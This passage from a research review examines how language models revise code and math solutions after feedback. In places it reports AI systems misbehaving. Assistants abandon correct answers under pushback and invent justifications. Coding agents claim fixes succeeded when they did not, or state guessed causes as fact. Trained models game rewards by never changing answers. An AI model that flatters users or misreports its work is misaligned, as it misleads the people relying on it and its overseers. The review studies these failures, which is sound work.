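In *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*, Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) varied how precisely they told models where a bug was, and measured whether the models fixed it and how much of the original code they preserved. They collected C++ programs from AtCoder, a programming contest site, and paired each wrong submission with a correct one by the same person. This gave them 640 bugs whose fixes changed at most five lines.

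DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning mode off, tried to repair each program under three conditions. The prompt either marked the exact faulty lines, marked a block containing those lines and some correct ones around them, or gave no location. The model always had the problem description, the error message and up to three failing tests, so even without a location it had more information than a plain verdict that the program was wrong.

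Liu and colleagues ran all this with two existing repair methods, allowing up to ten rounds each. ChatRepair keeps a conversation going and feeds the results of earlier attempts back to the model. CodeCorrector has the model work out a direction for the repair before writing the patch.

| Location given | CodeCorrector, repaired | ChatRepair, repaired | CodeCorrector, code preserved | ChatRepair, code preserved |
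|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lines | 295 (46%) | 292 (46%) | 85% | 92% |
| Surrounding block | 179 (28%) | 237 (37%) | 75% | 83% |
| None | 112 (18%) | 205 (32%) | 54% | 85% |

The last two columns give the share of lines in the repaired program that come from the original. With the exact lines marked, both methods fixed more bugs and kept more of the code. CodeCorrector's share rose more, from 54 to 85 percent, presumably because it had been rewriting whole programs when the lines weren't marked.

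Marking a block was less useful. It helped CodeCorrector, but ChatRepair preserved slightly less code with a marked block than with no location. The model may treat every marked line as a possible error and rewrite correct lines too. However, the difference is only two percentage points, and if the averages cover only successful repairs, each comes from a different set of bugs.

Giving the model the exact lines helped much more here than in the studies of real projects, where it barely changed how many bugs GPT-5 mini fixed. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning was a weaker reviser, and contest programs contain subtle algorithmic errors that a bug report doesn't help to find. Liu and colleagues also ran GPT-5 on 211 of the harder bugs, and it repaired 175 before they raised its reasoning effort to high. They gave it the exact lines every time, so it is unclear how much it needed them.

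That study took the true locations from the correct submissions. *Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested locations that a model had to find. In its system, AdaPatcher, a locator reads the program, a failing test and a record of how the variables changed while the program ran, and puts a minus sign in front of each line it predicts is wrong. A modifier then rewrites the program using those marks. Dai and colleagues trained the locator, a version of the small open model CodeLlama 7B, on pairs of wrong and corrected submissions, each pair by the same programmer.

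Larger models also served as the modifier, with marks from either the trained locator or the larger model itself. The test set had 1,668 programs.

| Modifier | Source of the marks | Repaired | Code preserved | Broke a passing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 62.8% | 27.4% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 63.3% | 50.1% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4o | Trained locator | 67.6% | 48.7% | 12.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | None | 53.6% | 34.1% | 24.9% |
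| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.0% | 68.9% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Trained locator | 53.2% | 61.2% | 26.6% |

Both models kept a much larger share of the code when given marks from either source. The marks also more than halved the share of programs in which GPT-4o's revision broke a previously passing test, but slightly raised that share for Claude.

The repair rates are less reliable, because Dai and colleagues didn't give GPT-4o and Claude credit for a correct program if the model had written it from scratch instead of repairing the faulty code. This probably lowered the scores of the runs without marks, where rewriting was most common. The locator was also given a failing test, which the unguided models were not. That probably doesn't explain the smaller edits, since test feedback didn't make edits more precise in Chai and colleagues' experiment.

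GPT-4o kept about as much code when it used its own error marks as when it used the trained locator's, although people who checked the marks found the trained locator's far more accurate. The size of an edit therefore seems to depend less on whether the marks are right than on whether there are any. Committing to particular lines before writing may be enough to make a rewrite less likely.

A smaller result from Zhu and colleagues fits this explanation. They tried several instructions on the open model Qwen3-14B. In one, they asked the model to locate the bug first and then fix it, without telling it where the bug was. This instruction cut the excess distance from 0.123 to 0.050, compared with 0.074 for the request to keep as much code as possible. It also raised the pass rate from 79.0 to 81.3 percent.

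On this evidence, pointers to specific lines reduce over-editing, but vague pointers may not. The studies don't compare pointers with an instruction to preserve the code. Dai and colleagues asked their unguided models only to correct the program. Also asking them to keep most of it would have been easy and might have achieved part of the same reduction. It probably wouldn't have achieved all of it, because many models in Chai and colleagues' tests still changed a lot of correct lines after such a request.

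### When the edit is too small

A reviser that changes only the marked text will fail whenever the repair is needed elsewhere. Dai and colleagues describe a program in which one function called two others, and the error was inside one of those two. The locator marked the lines that made the calls, and the modifier changed those lines but left the faulty function as it was.

Training can make a model rely too heavily on the error locations it is given. When Dai and colleagues trained the CodeLlama modifier only on true locations, it repaired 27.9 percent of the programs and broke passing tests in 26.9 percent. They then added examples with locations predicted by the locator, some of them wrong, but kept the correct program as the target. The repair rate rose to 32.1 percent and the breakage rate fell to 16.7 percent. A version of CodeLlama trained without any locations repaired 28.1 percent,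 so locations improved the repair rate only when the training included some wrong ones.

Complicated repairs also seem to benefit less from exact locations. Liu and colleagues sorted their bugs by how many kinds of change the fix needed, such as inserting, deleting or moving code. Removing the location clearly reduced the chance of repairing the simplest bugs. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant for bugs that needed all four kinds of change, but there were only 83 of these. The limit of five changed lines also excluded the bugs most likely to need a wide edit.

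Asking for small edits carries the same risk even when the model isn't told where the error is. Zhu and colleagues limited Qwen3-14B to three changed lines, which produced the smallest edits of all and hardly affected its pass rate. But no function in their set needed more than two, so the limit never ruled out a correct fix. In *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 repaired programs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Asking it for minimal changes lowered its pass rate from 69.5 to 56.0 percent. On Python, the same request raised it slightly.

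Narrow edits are a bigger problem in written reasoning than in code. In the pen program, correcting the second line is enough, because the third line uses whatever value `left` has. In the written solution, step 3 contains the wrong number, so the pointer should also cover the steps that depend on the error.

A minimal fix can also be the wrong goal. Chai and colleagues found that, of the repairs that fixed every planted bug but changed extra lines, 1.9 percent had scored badly because they corrected a real error in the original code, which was assumed to be correct. A reviser that changed only the marked line would have missed that error.

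### Training that rewards only the result

Ke and colleagues trace part of the problem to how models learn to repair code. In a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, a model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. If the score depends only on whether the program passes its tests, a one-line fix and a complete rewrite that both pass earn the same reward.

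They trained two small open models this way, the 3 and 7 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and tracked the edit cost: the number of lines inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the number of lines in the faulty program. As training went on, the models repaired more programs, but the edit cost also rose, eventually passing 0.6. Rewriting is probably easier to learn than targeted repair, because a model can fix a program that way without finding the bug.

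Their remedy is a small penalty for large edits:

R = 1 − T × β × P for a correct repair, and R = 0 for an incorrect one.

P compares a repair's edit cost with the costs of the other correct repairs in its group. It is the logistic function of (cost − mean)/standard deviation, so it lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 for an average edit. β sets the size of the penalty. T is 1 if the share of correct repairs in the group reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, so the model isn't penalized for large edits on problems it can't yet solve.

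In the main Python run with the 7-billion-parameter model, β was 0.05 and the threshold was 80 percent. A correct repair earned a reward of 0.987 if its edit was one standard deviation smaller than average, and 0.963 if it was one standard deviation larger. This small difference can still matter because GRPO compares answers within a group, and when all the repairs in a group are correct, only the size of the edit makes their rewards differ.

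Each cell in the table gives the share of attempts that passed the tests, followed by the share that passed with an edit cost no higher than that of the reference fix.

| Model and language | Before training | Rewarded for passing | Rewarded for passing with small edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3% / 60.7% | 89.8% / 47.4% | 91.2% / 81.6% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% / 36.7% | 68.4% / 8.5% | 68.7% / 68.1% |
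| 3B, Python | 53.8% / 33.7% | 80.5% / 34.3% | 79.1% / 68.0% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% / 34.1% | 47.9% / 18.6% | 52.6% / 37.4% |

The effect is clearest in the 7B model's results on Verilog. Almost two thirds of its successful repairs were minimal before training, but only about one in eight were after training for correctness alone. With the edit penalty, nearly all of them were minimal, and the pass rate was just as high. The Verilog result may overstate the method's benefit, because models planted both the training and test bugs in programs from the same collection. The 164 Python test programs, by contrast, contain bugs that people wrote.

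One of the Python programs should round a number to the nearest integer and round halves away from zero, but the faulty version has the two rounding directions swapped. The model trained with the edit penalty swapped them back by changing two lines. The model trained only for correctness rewrote the function, but its version rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15 and drops the original's handling of empty input.

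The threshold made little difference. Applying the penalty to every group gave a pass rate of 90.7 percent on Python and minimal repairs in 81.7 percent of attempts, almost the same as before. A penalty five times as large lowered these figures to 88.8 and 77.9 percent.

Zhu and colleagues independently found that a similar reward works. Their reward gives a failed repair −0.2 and a passing one 0.1 minus its excess distance. The pen program with the extra check would score 0.1 − 0.31 = −0.21, slightly worse than a program that fails. Two harmless lines draw such a harsh penalty because the program is so short.

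Qwen3-4B, another small open model, was trained and then tested on kinds of bugs that weren't in its training data. With a reward for correctness alone, it passed 73.5 percent of the tests with an excess distance of 0.189. With the full reward, it passed 78.2 percent with an excess distance of 0.050. Its repairs to real Java bugs also became smaller, falling from an average of 51.9 changed tokens to 35.3, though it fixed only about 7 percent of those bugs both before and after training.

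Training the model to imitate minimal fixes worked badly. It repaired 93.2 percent of bugs of the kinds it had seen but only 45.8 percent of other bugs, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6 to 17.7 percent. With reinforcement learning, that score stayed at about 32.6 percent.

None of these trained models received a pointer, so training can supply much of the restraint that a pointer provides. The pointer's remaining use is to help a model find errors it would otherwise miss.

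### Over-editing in prose

Excess distance would also work for prose, measured in words instead of tokens, wherever the minimal fix is known. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in answers, so the minimal fix for each is the original answer. Comparing each revision with the original would show how much else the reviser changed in response to a verdict, a description of the problem or a suggested correction.

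Most prose has no such reference, and a larger edit is more often welcome. Changing one word can force a change elsewhere in the sentence, and a writer who asks for a correction may also like a smoother paragraph. The model that Ki and Carpuat trained to fix marked errors in translations also rewrote other phrases to sound more natural. Such rewriting improves a travel guide, but it could change the terms of a contract whose wording two parties have agreed on.

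Model judges may encourage this kind of rewriting. The judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested seemed to rate general polish about as highly as a corrected error. A model trained on such preferences could learn to rewrite correct sentences for much the same reason that a model trained only on test results learns to rewrite correct code.

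## False pointers and confabulated fixes

Over-editing begins with a real error, but a critic can also point to an error that doesn't exist, and a model can report a fix it never made. These three failures need different checks.

| Failure | Example from the pen problem | What the final answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Broken work | A critic wrongly faults 36 − 4 = 32. The model changes it to 36 − 8 = 28 and answers 3.5. | A right answer became wrong. |
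| Unfinished fix | Step 2 reads 36 − 4 = 34. The model rewords the step, keeps the 34, and says it has corrected the subtraction. | The answer is still wrong. |
| False account | The model changes 34 to 32 and answers 4, then says its mistake was miscounting the boxes. | Nothing, because the answer is right. |

Comparing answers before and after revision is enough to catch work that the revision broke and wrong answers that an unfinished fix left in place. A false claim that the fix succeeded appears only in the model's own report. The report can also be false when the revision is good, as in Huang and colleagues' gift-bag example.

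### Why naming a place could hurt or help

A user who tells a model "Step 2 is wrong" assumes that step 2 contains an error. A model that tends to do as it's told may look for something there to change, and the pointer makes that easy. A request to check the work at least lets the model reply that everything is fine.

A specific criticism is easier to check than a general one. A model told that 36 − 4 = 32 is wrong can redo one subtraction and reject the criticism, but a model told only that its answer is wrong has to check the whole solution before rejecting it.

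Both arguments have a weak point. Telling a model only that its output is wrong also presupposes an error, so pointing to a specific place is worse only if having a place to change makes the model more likely to comply. Being able to check a claim protects the model only if it checks the claim and acts on the result.

It also matters whether the output was correct to begin with. If a critic names the wrong step of a wrong solution, the location is false, but the critic is still right that the solution contains an error, as with the misleading file lists in Shi and colleagues' study. If the solution was already correct, no change can improve the answer.

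### Pushback without a location

The best-known experiments on false criticism don't tell the model where the supposed error is. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants questions and replied to their answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In one example, GPT-4 correctly answered that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. When challenged, it apologized, changed its answer to India and gave a false justification citing United Nations data. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions, and the assistants often abandoned answers even when they had expressed high confidence in them.

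*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version called the FlipFlop experiment, which tested ten models on seven classification tasks with five ways of challenging an answer. Across 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46 percent of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points.

After "Are you sure?", models abandoned 24.8 percent of their right answers and 36.4 percent of their wrong ones. After "I don't think so, are you sure?", they abandoned 54.4 and 68.9 percent. Asserting an error therefore more than doubled the share of right answers abandoned, even without any hint of where the error might be. This supports the worry about taking an error for granted, but the worry applies to verdicts as much as to pointers.

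Those models are old, but the behavior has persisted. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 13 versions of open models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped an answer when a user objected, but every version trained further as an assistant did drop answers. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

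Sharma and colleagues trace part of the problem to training on human preferences, since people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them to a correct one, but that can't be the only cause. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions, then told it that each answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this lowered accuracy by 4.1 points before the last stage of training and by 9.2 points after it. That stage rewarded verified correct predictions over incorrect ones and used no human preferences.

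The same experiment compares false and true verdicts. Depending on the stage of training, the model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its right answers and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. At those rates, telling the model that every answer is wrong would raise its accuracy only if it started below roughly 16 to 21 percent.

Stronger models with tools are also vulnerable. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies agents that judge other agents' work. Each judge saw a note, attributed to a domain expert, that contradicted the verdict it would otherwise have reached. On one set of 82 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 29 of its 61 right verdicts (48 percent) and 15 of its 21 wrong ones (71 percent). A deliberately hedged remark overturned far fewer right verdicts, 11 percent on average across four judges and five datasets.

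### Challenges that name the disputed point

A fair test of whether a false pointer does more harm than a false verdict would start with correct solutions. It would tell the model either that the answer is wrong or that a particular step is wrong, in the same tone and with no alternative answer. The control would be a neutral request to check the solution. No published experiment seems to make this comparison, so the question remains open.

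*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) comes closest to testing false pointers. It collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, then challenged one model with material from the other. One of the two had always answered correctly, so a model that was wrong was challenged with material from a correct model, and a model that was right faced a false challenge. For one kind of challenge, another model found the first point where the two arguments diverged and turned it into a short objection.

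The table shows how often eight models switched to the challenger's answer, on average.

| Challenge | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The other answer, presented formally | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| The point where the arguments diverge | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| The other model's full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

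The models changed wrong answers more often than right ones under every kind of challenge, so they had some ability to tell good objections from bad. But they also accepted many false objections. If a critic disputed every answer by naming the point of divergence, only models that started below about 61 percent accuracy would improve.

On average, models gave up slightly fewer right answers when a challenge named the disputed point than when it asked whether they were sure and suggested another answer. But individual models differed, with four giving up more right answers when the challenge named a point and four giving up fewer. GPT-4.1 gave up 35.2 percent when the challenge named a point and 10.2 percent when it suggested another answer, while Llama 3.3 70B gave up 59.8 and 88.9 percent. Some models may yield mainly when given a reason, and others mainly when given another answer.

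This still doesn't compare pointers with verdicts. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" offers an alternative, which a bare verdict doesn't. The objections about a disputed point can also reveal the alternative. In Kim and Khashabi's printed example, the objection describes a sarcastic remark as a "horse laugh", the wording of one of the options. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) identifies a similar problem in SycEval, another test of how models respond to challenges, where some of the challenges compared name an answer and others don't.

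Changing how the disagreement was presented helped more than changing its content. When the model saw both answers and had to choose between them, the rate of good switches exceeded the rate of bad ones by 24.6 points. With the same reasoning presented as a user's objection, the difference was 21.1 points.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, tested feedback that points to numbered steps. An open model, Nemotron 3 Super, wrote 1,920 solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME, and 80 percent had the right answer. Four other models worked together to examine each solution and list the steps they judged faulty. They flagged 372 of the 384 wrong solutions, but also 505 of the 1,536 right ones. Nemotron then retried the problem twice for each flagged solution, once with only the step numbers and once with the other models' explanations and severity ratings as well.

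| Feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|
| Step numbers | 39.2% | 5.3% |
| Step numbers, explanation and severity | 48.7% | 3.6% |

Pointing to errors in solutions that had the right answer did little damage here. One reason is probably that the prompt told the model to solve the problem again from scratch and use the flagged steps only to decide what to distrust, so it could comply without changing any particular step. Also, some of the pointers were probably correct, since a solution can reach the right answer through flawed steps.

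The explanations seem to have helped with both kinds of solution, which fits the idea that specific claims are easier to check. But the model broke only nine fewer correct solutions with explanations than with step numbers alone, 18 compared with 27. It also produced 49 outputs without a readable answer when it had only step numbers, and 27 when it had explanations. These counted as wrong, so they could account for up to half of the total advantage. And because Wang and colleagues tested neither a plain retry nor a bare verdict, the model may have lost some of the 27 correct solutions on any second attempt.

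### Checking a claim before acting on it

Bug reports offer a better test of whether models check specific claims. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) gave agents 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in which the developers' fix had already been applied. Each agent received the original bug report, which described in detail a bug that no longer existed. The right response was to leave the code alone, though agents could add tests or comments.

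Across five models, agents made unnecessary changes to the code in 35 to 65 percent of cases. They could have checked whether the bug was already fixed, since they had a working environment and a change history whose latest entry was the fix. When the project also contained a passing test for the bug, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still changed the code in 27.3 percent of cases.

Different instructions separate noticing that a report is false from acting on that knowledge.

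| Instruction to Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticed the bug was gone | Left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 79.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it's gone | 81.0% | 80.5% |

Telling the agent to reproduce the bug made it more likely to discover that there wasn't one, but no more likely to leave the code alone. With this instruction, the share of cases in which GPT-5.4 mini left the code unchanged fell from 60.5 to 47.5 percent. Only explicit permission to do nothing helped, raising that share to 88.5 percent. More reasoning had no significant effect. A model can evidently find that a claim is false and still change the code because the task seems to require it.

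That permission also made agents more likely to ignore true reports. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 tasks in which an earlier patch had failed to fix the bug. Given only the report, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7 percent of these cases, and permission to do nothing raised the figure to 81.3 percent. With only the report, Sonnet changed the code more often when the bug was gone (35 percent) than when it was still there (29.3 percent). That difference is within the margin of error, but GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern more strongly, with 39.5 and 22.7 percent. The agents may have mistaken the failed patches for finished fixes.

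This study also doesn't include a comparison with a false verdict, such as "this project contains a bug." Because it counts every unnecessary change as a failure, it doesn't show how many of those changes broke anything.

Careful reading may not be enough to reject a specific but false claim. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a supposed security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. More than 80 agents endorsed the report, including some assigned to refute it, but a single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist. The case for specific pointers is therefore strongest when the reviser can check them, for example with a calculation or a test, and weaker when it can only judge whether the criticism sounds right.

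### Critics that invent errors

The effect of false pointers also depends on how often critics produce them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to review code. Each of its comments points to a specific passage by quoting it and explains what is wrong with it. The researchers paid experienced programmers to plant subtle bugs so that the bugs' locations would be known.

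CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented far more. A critique that made more claims was more likely to include the real bug and more likely to include a false one, and models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more.

McAleese and colleagues built a search method that makes this trade-off adjustable. It repeatedly forces the critic to quote another passage and comment on it, then scores each complete critique as

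score = r + λh,

where r is a quality rating from a model trained on human judgments, h is the number of quoted passages and λ sets how much each extra passage counts. A higher λ favors longer critiques, which catch more bugs and invent more. The researchers didn't know which balance would be best for training. When people edited CriticGPT's comments, the resulting critiques caught about as many bugs and invented fewer, largely because the reviewers deleted some of the comments.

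The share of pointers that are false also depends on how many steps in the work are wrong. Suppose a critic flags 80 percent of wrong steps and 10 percent of right ones. If 40 percent of the steps are wrong, 84 percent of its pointers are true. If only 5 percent are wrong, the figure drops to 30 percent, because the same critic has more right steps to misjudge and fewer wrong ones to catch. As models improve, a growing share of the pointers they receive from a critic of fixed skill will therefore be false.

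In Wang and colleagues' results, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6's error flags varied widely between benchmarks. On Hard2Verify, where about 42 percent of the steps are wrong, 81.7 percent of the steps it flagged contained an error according to the human labels. On DeltaBench, which has longer solutions and rarer errors, only 17.3 percent of the sections it flagged had been marked as wrong or useless. The rarity of errors explains only part of this gap. The reported scores imply that Opus also flagged more of the sound work on DeltaBench, about 31 percent of sound sections compared with about 10 percent of sound steps on Hard2Verify, though annotators may have missed some errors in such long solutions.

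Combining critics shifts the tradeoff between finding more errors and raising fewer false flags, but doesn't remove it. Three copies of GPT-OSS-120B each found 40 to 44 percent of the marked sections in DeltaBench, and about 20 percent of their flags were correct. Pooling all their flags raised the share of sections found to 61.5 percent but lowered the share of correct flags to 17.2 percent. Keeping only the flags that most of the copies agreed on found 40.5 percent of the sections, and 21.6 percent of those flags were correct.

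Software maintainers already face this problem. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole projects for bugs that the maintainers later fixed. The best of ten models found 20.8 percent of them, and no more than 8.1 percent of any model's reports matched one of these bugs. Some of the unmatched reports described real bugs that the maintainers hadn't fixed.

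Asking a critic for more detail may make its feedback less accurate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct programs to be faulty, and that more elaborate prompts could lead them to invent more errors. A critic that has to name and explain an error may report one because the task calls for it, just as an agent given a bug report makes a change because the report calls for one.

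### Fixes that didn't work and causes that weren't there

Unfinished fixes are common in everyday programming. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) describes a user who reported that a program's database tables were missing. The agent added code in a plausible place to create them and said this ensured the tables would exist. After a restart, the user got the same errors. The new code called a routine that discarded every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment.

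Yang and colleagues compared 435 randomly chosen work reports with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37.2 percent), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. These reports cover all kinds of programming work, so the figure isn't specific to revisions made after feedback.

The researchers also examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then retracted. A retraction is weak evidence of an error because models readily admit to mistakes they haven't made, so Yang and colleagues also checked each claim against the records. Overstated success accounted for 69.3 percent of the claims and faulty technical explanations for 12.4 percent. The second figure is probably an underestimate, because users notice when a program still crashes but have little reason to question the explanation of a bug that has gone away.

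Agents also claim success after feedback to the contrary. In *AgentSWE* (2026), models built other agents and received scores as they worked. One round after a judge reported no matching citations, Qwen3.6 described its web research agent as complete, with every citation leading to its source. In the part of the study that covers building and improving agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which described the work as complete, and none of the 21 that described it as partly complete or failed.

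A failed outcome alone doesn't prove that the agent's report was misleading, because that also depends on what the agent had observed and whether it disclosed the problem (*AgentDecept*, 2026). If an agent says "I changed step 2, but I'm not sure that fixes it" and the error remains, it hasn't misreported anything. Some revisions fail to address the feedback even when it is clear. *Seq@K* (2026) describes a case in which the model kept changing material that the feedback hadn't questioned, so the same requirement failed in all five attempts.

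False accounts are the hardest to detect. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an app played no sound, and a preliminary assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving audio. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that this component produced a silent stream. Bypassing a larger group of components later restored the sound but didn't show which of them was at fault, so the agent's explanation was still a guess.

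Success rates are a poor measure of how many false claims a model makes. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) counted the false statements that four models made while fixing bugs. Successful runs contained 17.9 on average and failed runs 25.2, mostly because failed runs contained more statements of every kind. Some false statements did no harm because the agent later corrected them or the patch didn't depend on them.

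A model can also write an explanation by working backward from an answer it already has. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), models had to write reasoning that would lead a student to a given wrong answer. One model correctly calculated 18, then changed the calculation for no reason to reach the required 36. A model explaining its own correction is in a similar position, since it has both the old and new answers and only has to connect them.

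Where a log of an agent's work exists, checking the agent's report against it helps find unsupported claims. Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into claims and compares each with the log. It caught 87 percent of the unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of its flags were correct.

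A written solution has no such log, but its original version can serve the same purpose. If the model says a particular step was the mistake, someone can change only that step, recalculate what follows and see whether the answer comes out right. For the pen problem, changing 34 to 32 in step 2 gives 4 pens each. Changing the number of boxes leaves the faulty subtraction in place, which shows that the claim about miscounted boxes is false.

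## Training models to revise from local and general feedback

Most of the experiments so far gave feedback to models that were not specially trained to use it. Ki and Carpuat's translation tests suggested that a small model may need such training before marked errors help it, so results from prompting alone can't show which kind of feedback is best for a model trained to revise.

Researchers have trained some models to revise output using feedback and others, called critics, to produce that feedback. They have also used feedback only during training, so that the model gives better first answers and may not need a critic afterward.

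### Global and local refiners

*GLoRe* (Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to revise solutions to word problems in two ways. In global refinement, the model sees only the question and its draft. In local refinement, it also sees a marker in front of the first wrong step. Every draft in the training data was wrong, so even in global refinement the model is in effect told that its draft is wrong.

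The training examples came from the models' own solutions, without human labels. For global refinement, the researchers paired a wrong solution with a right one to the same question. For local refinement, they also needed the location of the first error. They estimated it by having the model finish the solution eight times from each step, and counted a step as sound if at least one attempt reached the right answer. In the pen problem, some continuations from 3 × 12 = 36 would reach 4, but continuations from 36 − 4 = 34 normally wouldn't, so the first error would be placed in step 2. The model then learned to turn the wrong solution into a right one with the same opening steps.

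These labels matched hand labels on 94 percent of 257 steps. They can be wrong when a bad step leads to the right answer by luck, or when the model cannot finish a solution that is sound so far.

When the system is in use, a trained critic has to place the marker. An outcome critic, trained to predict whether the final answer will be right, did this poorly because it can predict failure before any error occurs. If the model usually gets division wrong, for example, the outcome critic gives a division problem a low score before the first step. A step critic trained on the eight-continuation labels judged 81 percent of steps correctly on the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K, compared with 73 percent for the outcome critic (both had 13 billion parameters). The outcome critic was better at judging finished solutions, with 85 percent correct compared with 80 percent for the step critic.

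The table shows the share of wrong drafts that each kind of revision corrected. SVAMP is a set of shorter word problems.

| Revision | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | SVAMP, 7B | SVAMP, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 20.3% | 28.1% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Local, located by the outcome critic | 18.2% | 26.2% | 9.0% | 22.9% |
| Local, located by the step critic | 21.1% | 28.3% | 11.0% | 23.7% |
| Global or local (step critic), whichever is right | 28.0% | 41.2% | 19.0% | 37.0% |

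Pointing to the error gave no clear advantage overall. The better critic improved local refinement in every column, so the true error locations would probably have improved it further. But local refinement has a weakness that a better critic wouldn't fix. One draft was correct up to a division by a fraction, which the model couldn't do. Local refinement kept the correct steps and reached the same division, while global refinement could solve the problem another way.

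Havrilla and colleagues say the two methods fixed largely different problems, which seems too strong. For the 13B model on GSM8K, the figures imply that the methods fixed about 15 percent of the wrong drafts in common and that each fixed another 13 percent that the other did not, so more than half of each method's corrections overlapped. Two global revisions of the same draft would also have fixed more problems than one, but the study doesn't measure how many more.

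Neither method worked well for deciding when to revise. Applying global refinement to every draft either raised accuracy by about a point at most or lowered it. Using the outcome critic to select among the draft, the global revision and the local revision raised the 13B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 53 to 65 percent. This was roughly 8 points higher than using the same critic to select among three solutions generated from scratch.

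### Learning to self-correct without pointers

Havrilla and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on a global refiner, rewarding it for fixing a wrong draft and penalizing it for making a right one wrong. The model learned to return the draft's answer unchanged, which avoids every penalty, and its accuracy stayed at 36 percent.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this kind of collapse and designed SCoRe, a method to prevent it. The model answers a question, is told that there might be an error, and answers again. During training, both attempts are scored against an answer key. The model is never told where an error is or, at test time, whether there is one.

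They first tried training Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate successful corrections. When the training data also included right answers that should stay the same, one version of the model stopped correcting anything, and its accuracy was 55.0 percent on both attempts. Imitation also taught the model to correct a fixed set of old mistakes, and it got worse at correcting the new mistakes it made after training.

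Ordinary reinforcement learning had a similar problem. On the training questions, a model can earn full reward by correcting its first answer or by getting the first answer right and leaving it alone. The second strategy is easier to learn, but a model that learns it does not learn how to correct its answers.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. In the first, it rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model can gain only by revising. In the second stage, it rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

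bonus = α(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2, breaking a right one costs 2, and leaving the result unchanged earns nothing. Taken literally, this gives the model a reason to fail at first on purpose, since a correction earns a total of 3 over both attempts and two right answers earn only 2. That doesn't seem to have happened, because first-attempt accuracy on competition math rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent.

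| Model and task | First attempt | Second attempt | Correction rate | Breakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, math | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| The same with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 15% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, code | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17% | 9% |
| The same with SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 32% | 6% |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares of all problems that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. In math, accuracy on the second attempt rose by 23 points: 7.4 from better first answers, 14.4 from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The model mostly learned when not to change its answer, which an outcome reward can teach without identifying where an error is. In code, most of the gain came from correcting more wrong answers.

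Both stages contributed to the improvement on math. The second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first attempt with the full method, 2.2 points higher without the first stage, and 2.6 points higher without the bonus.

### Training a model to check each step

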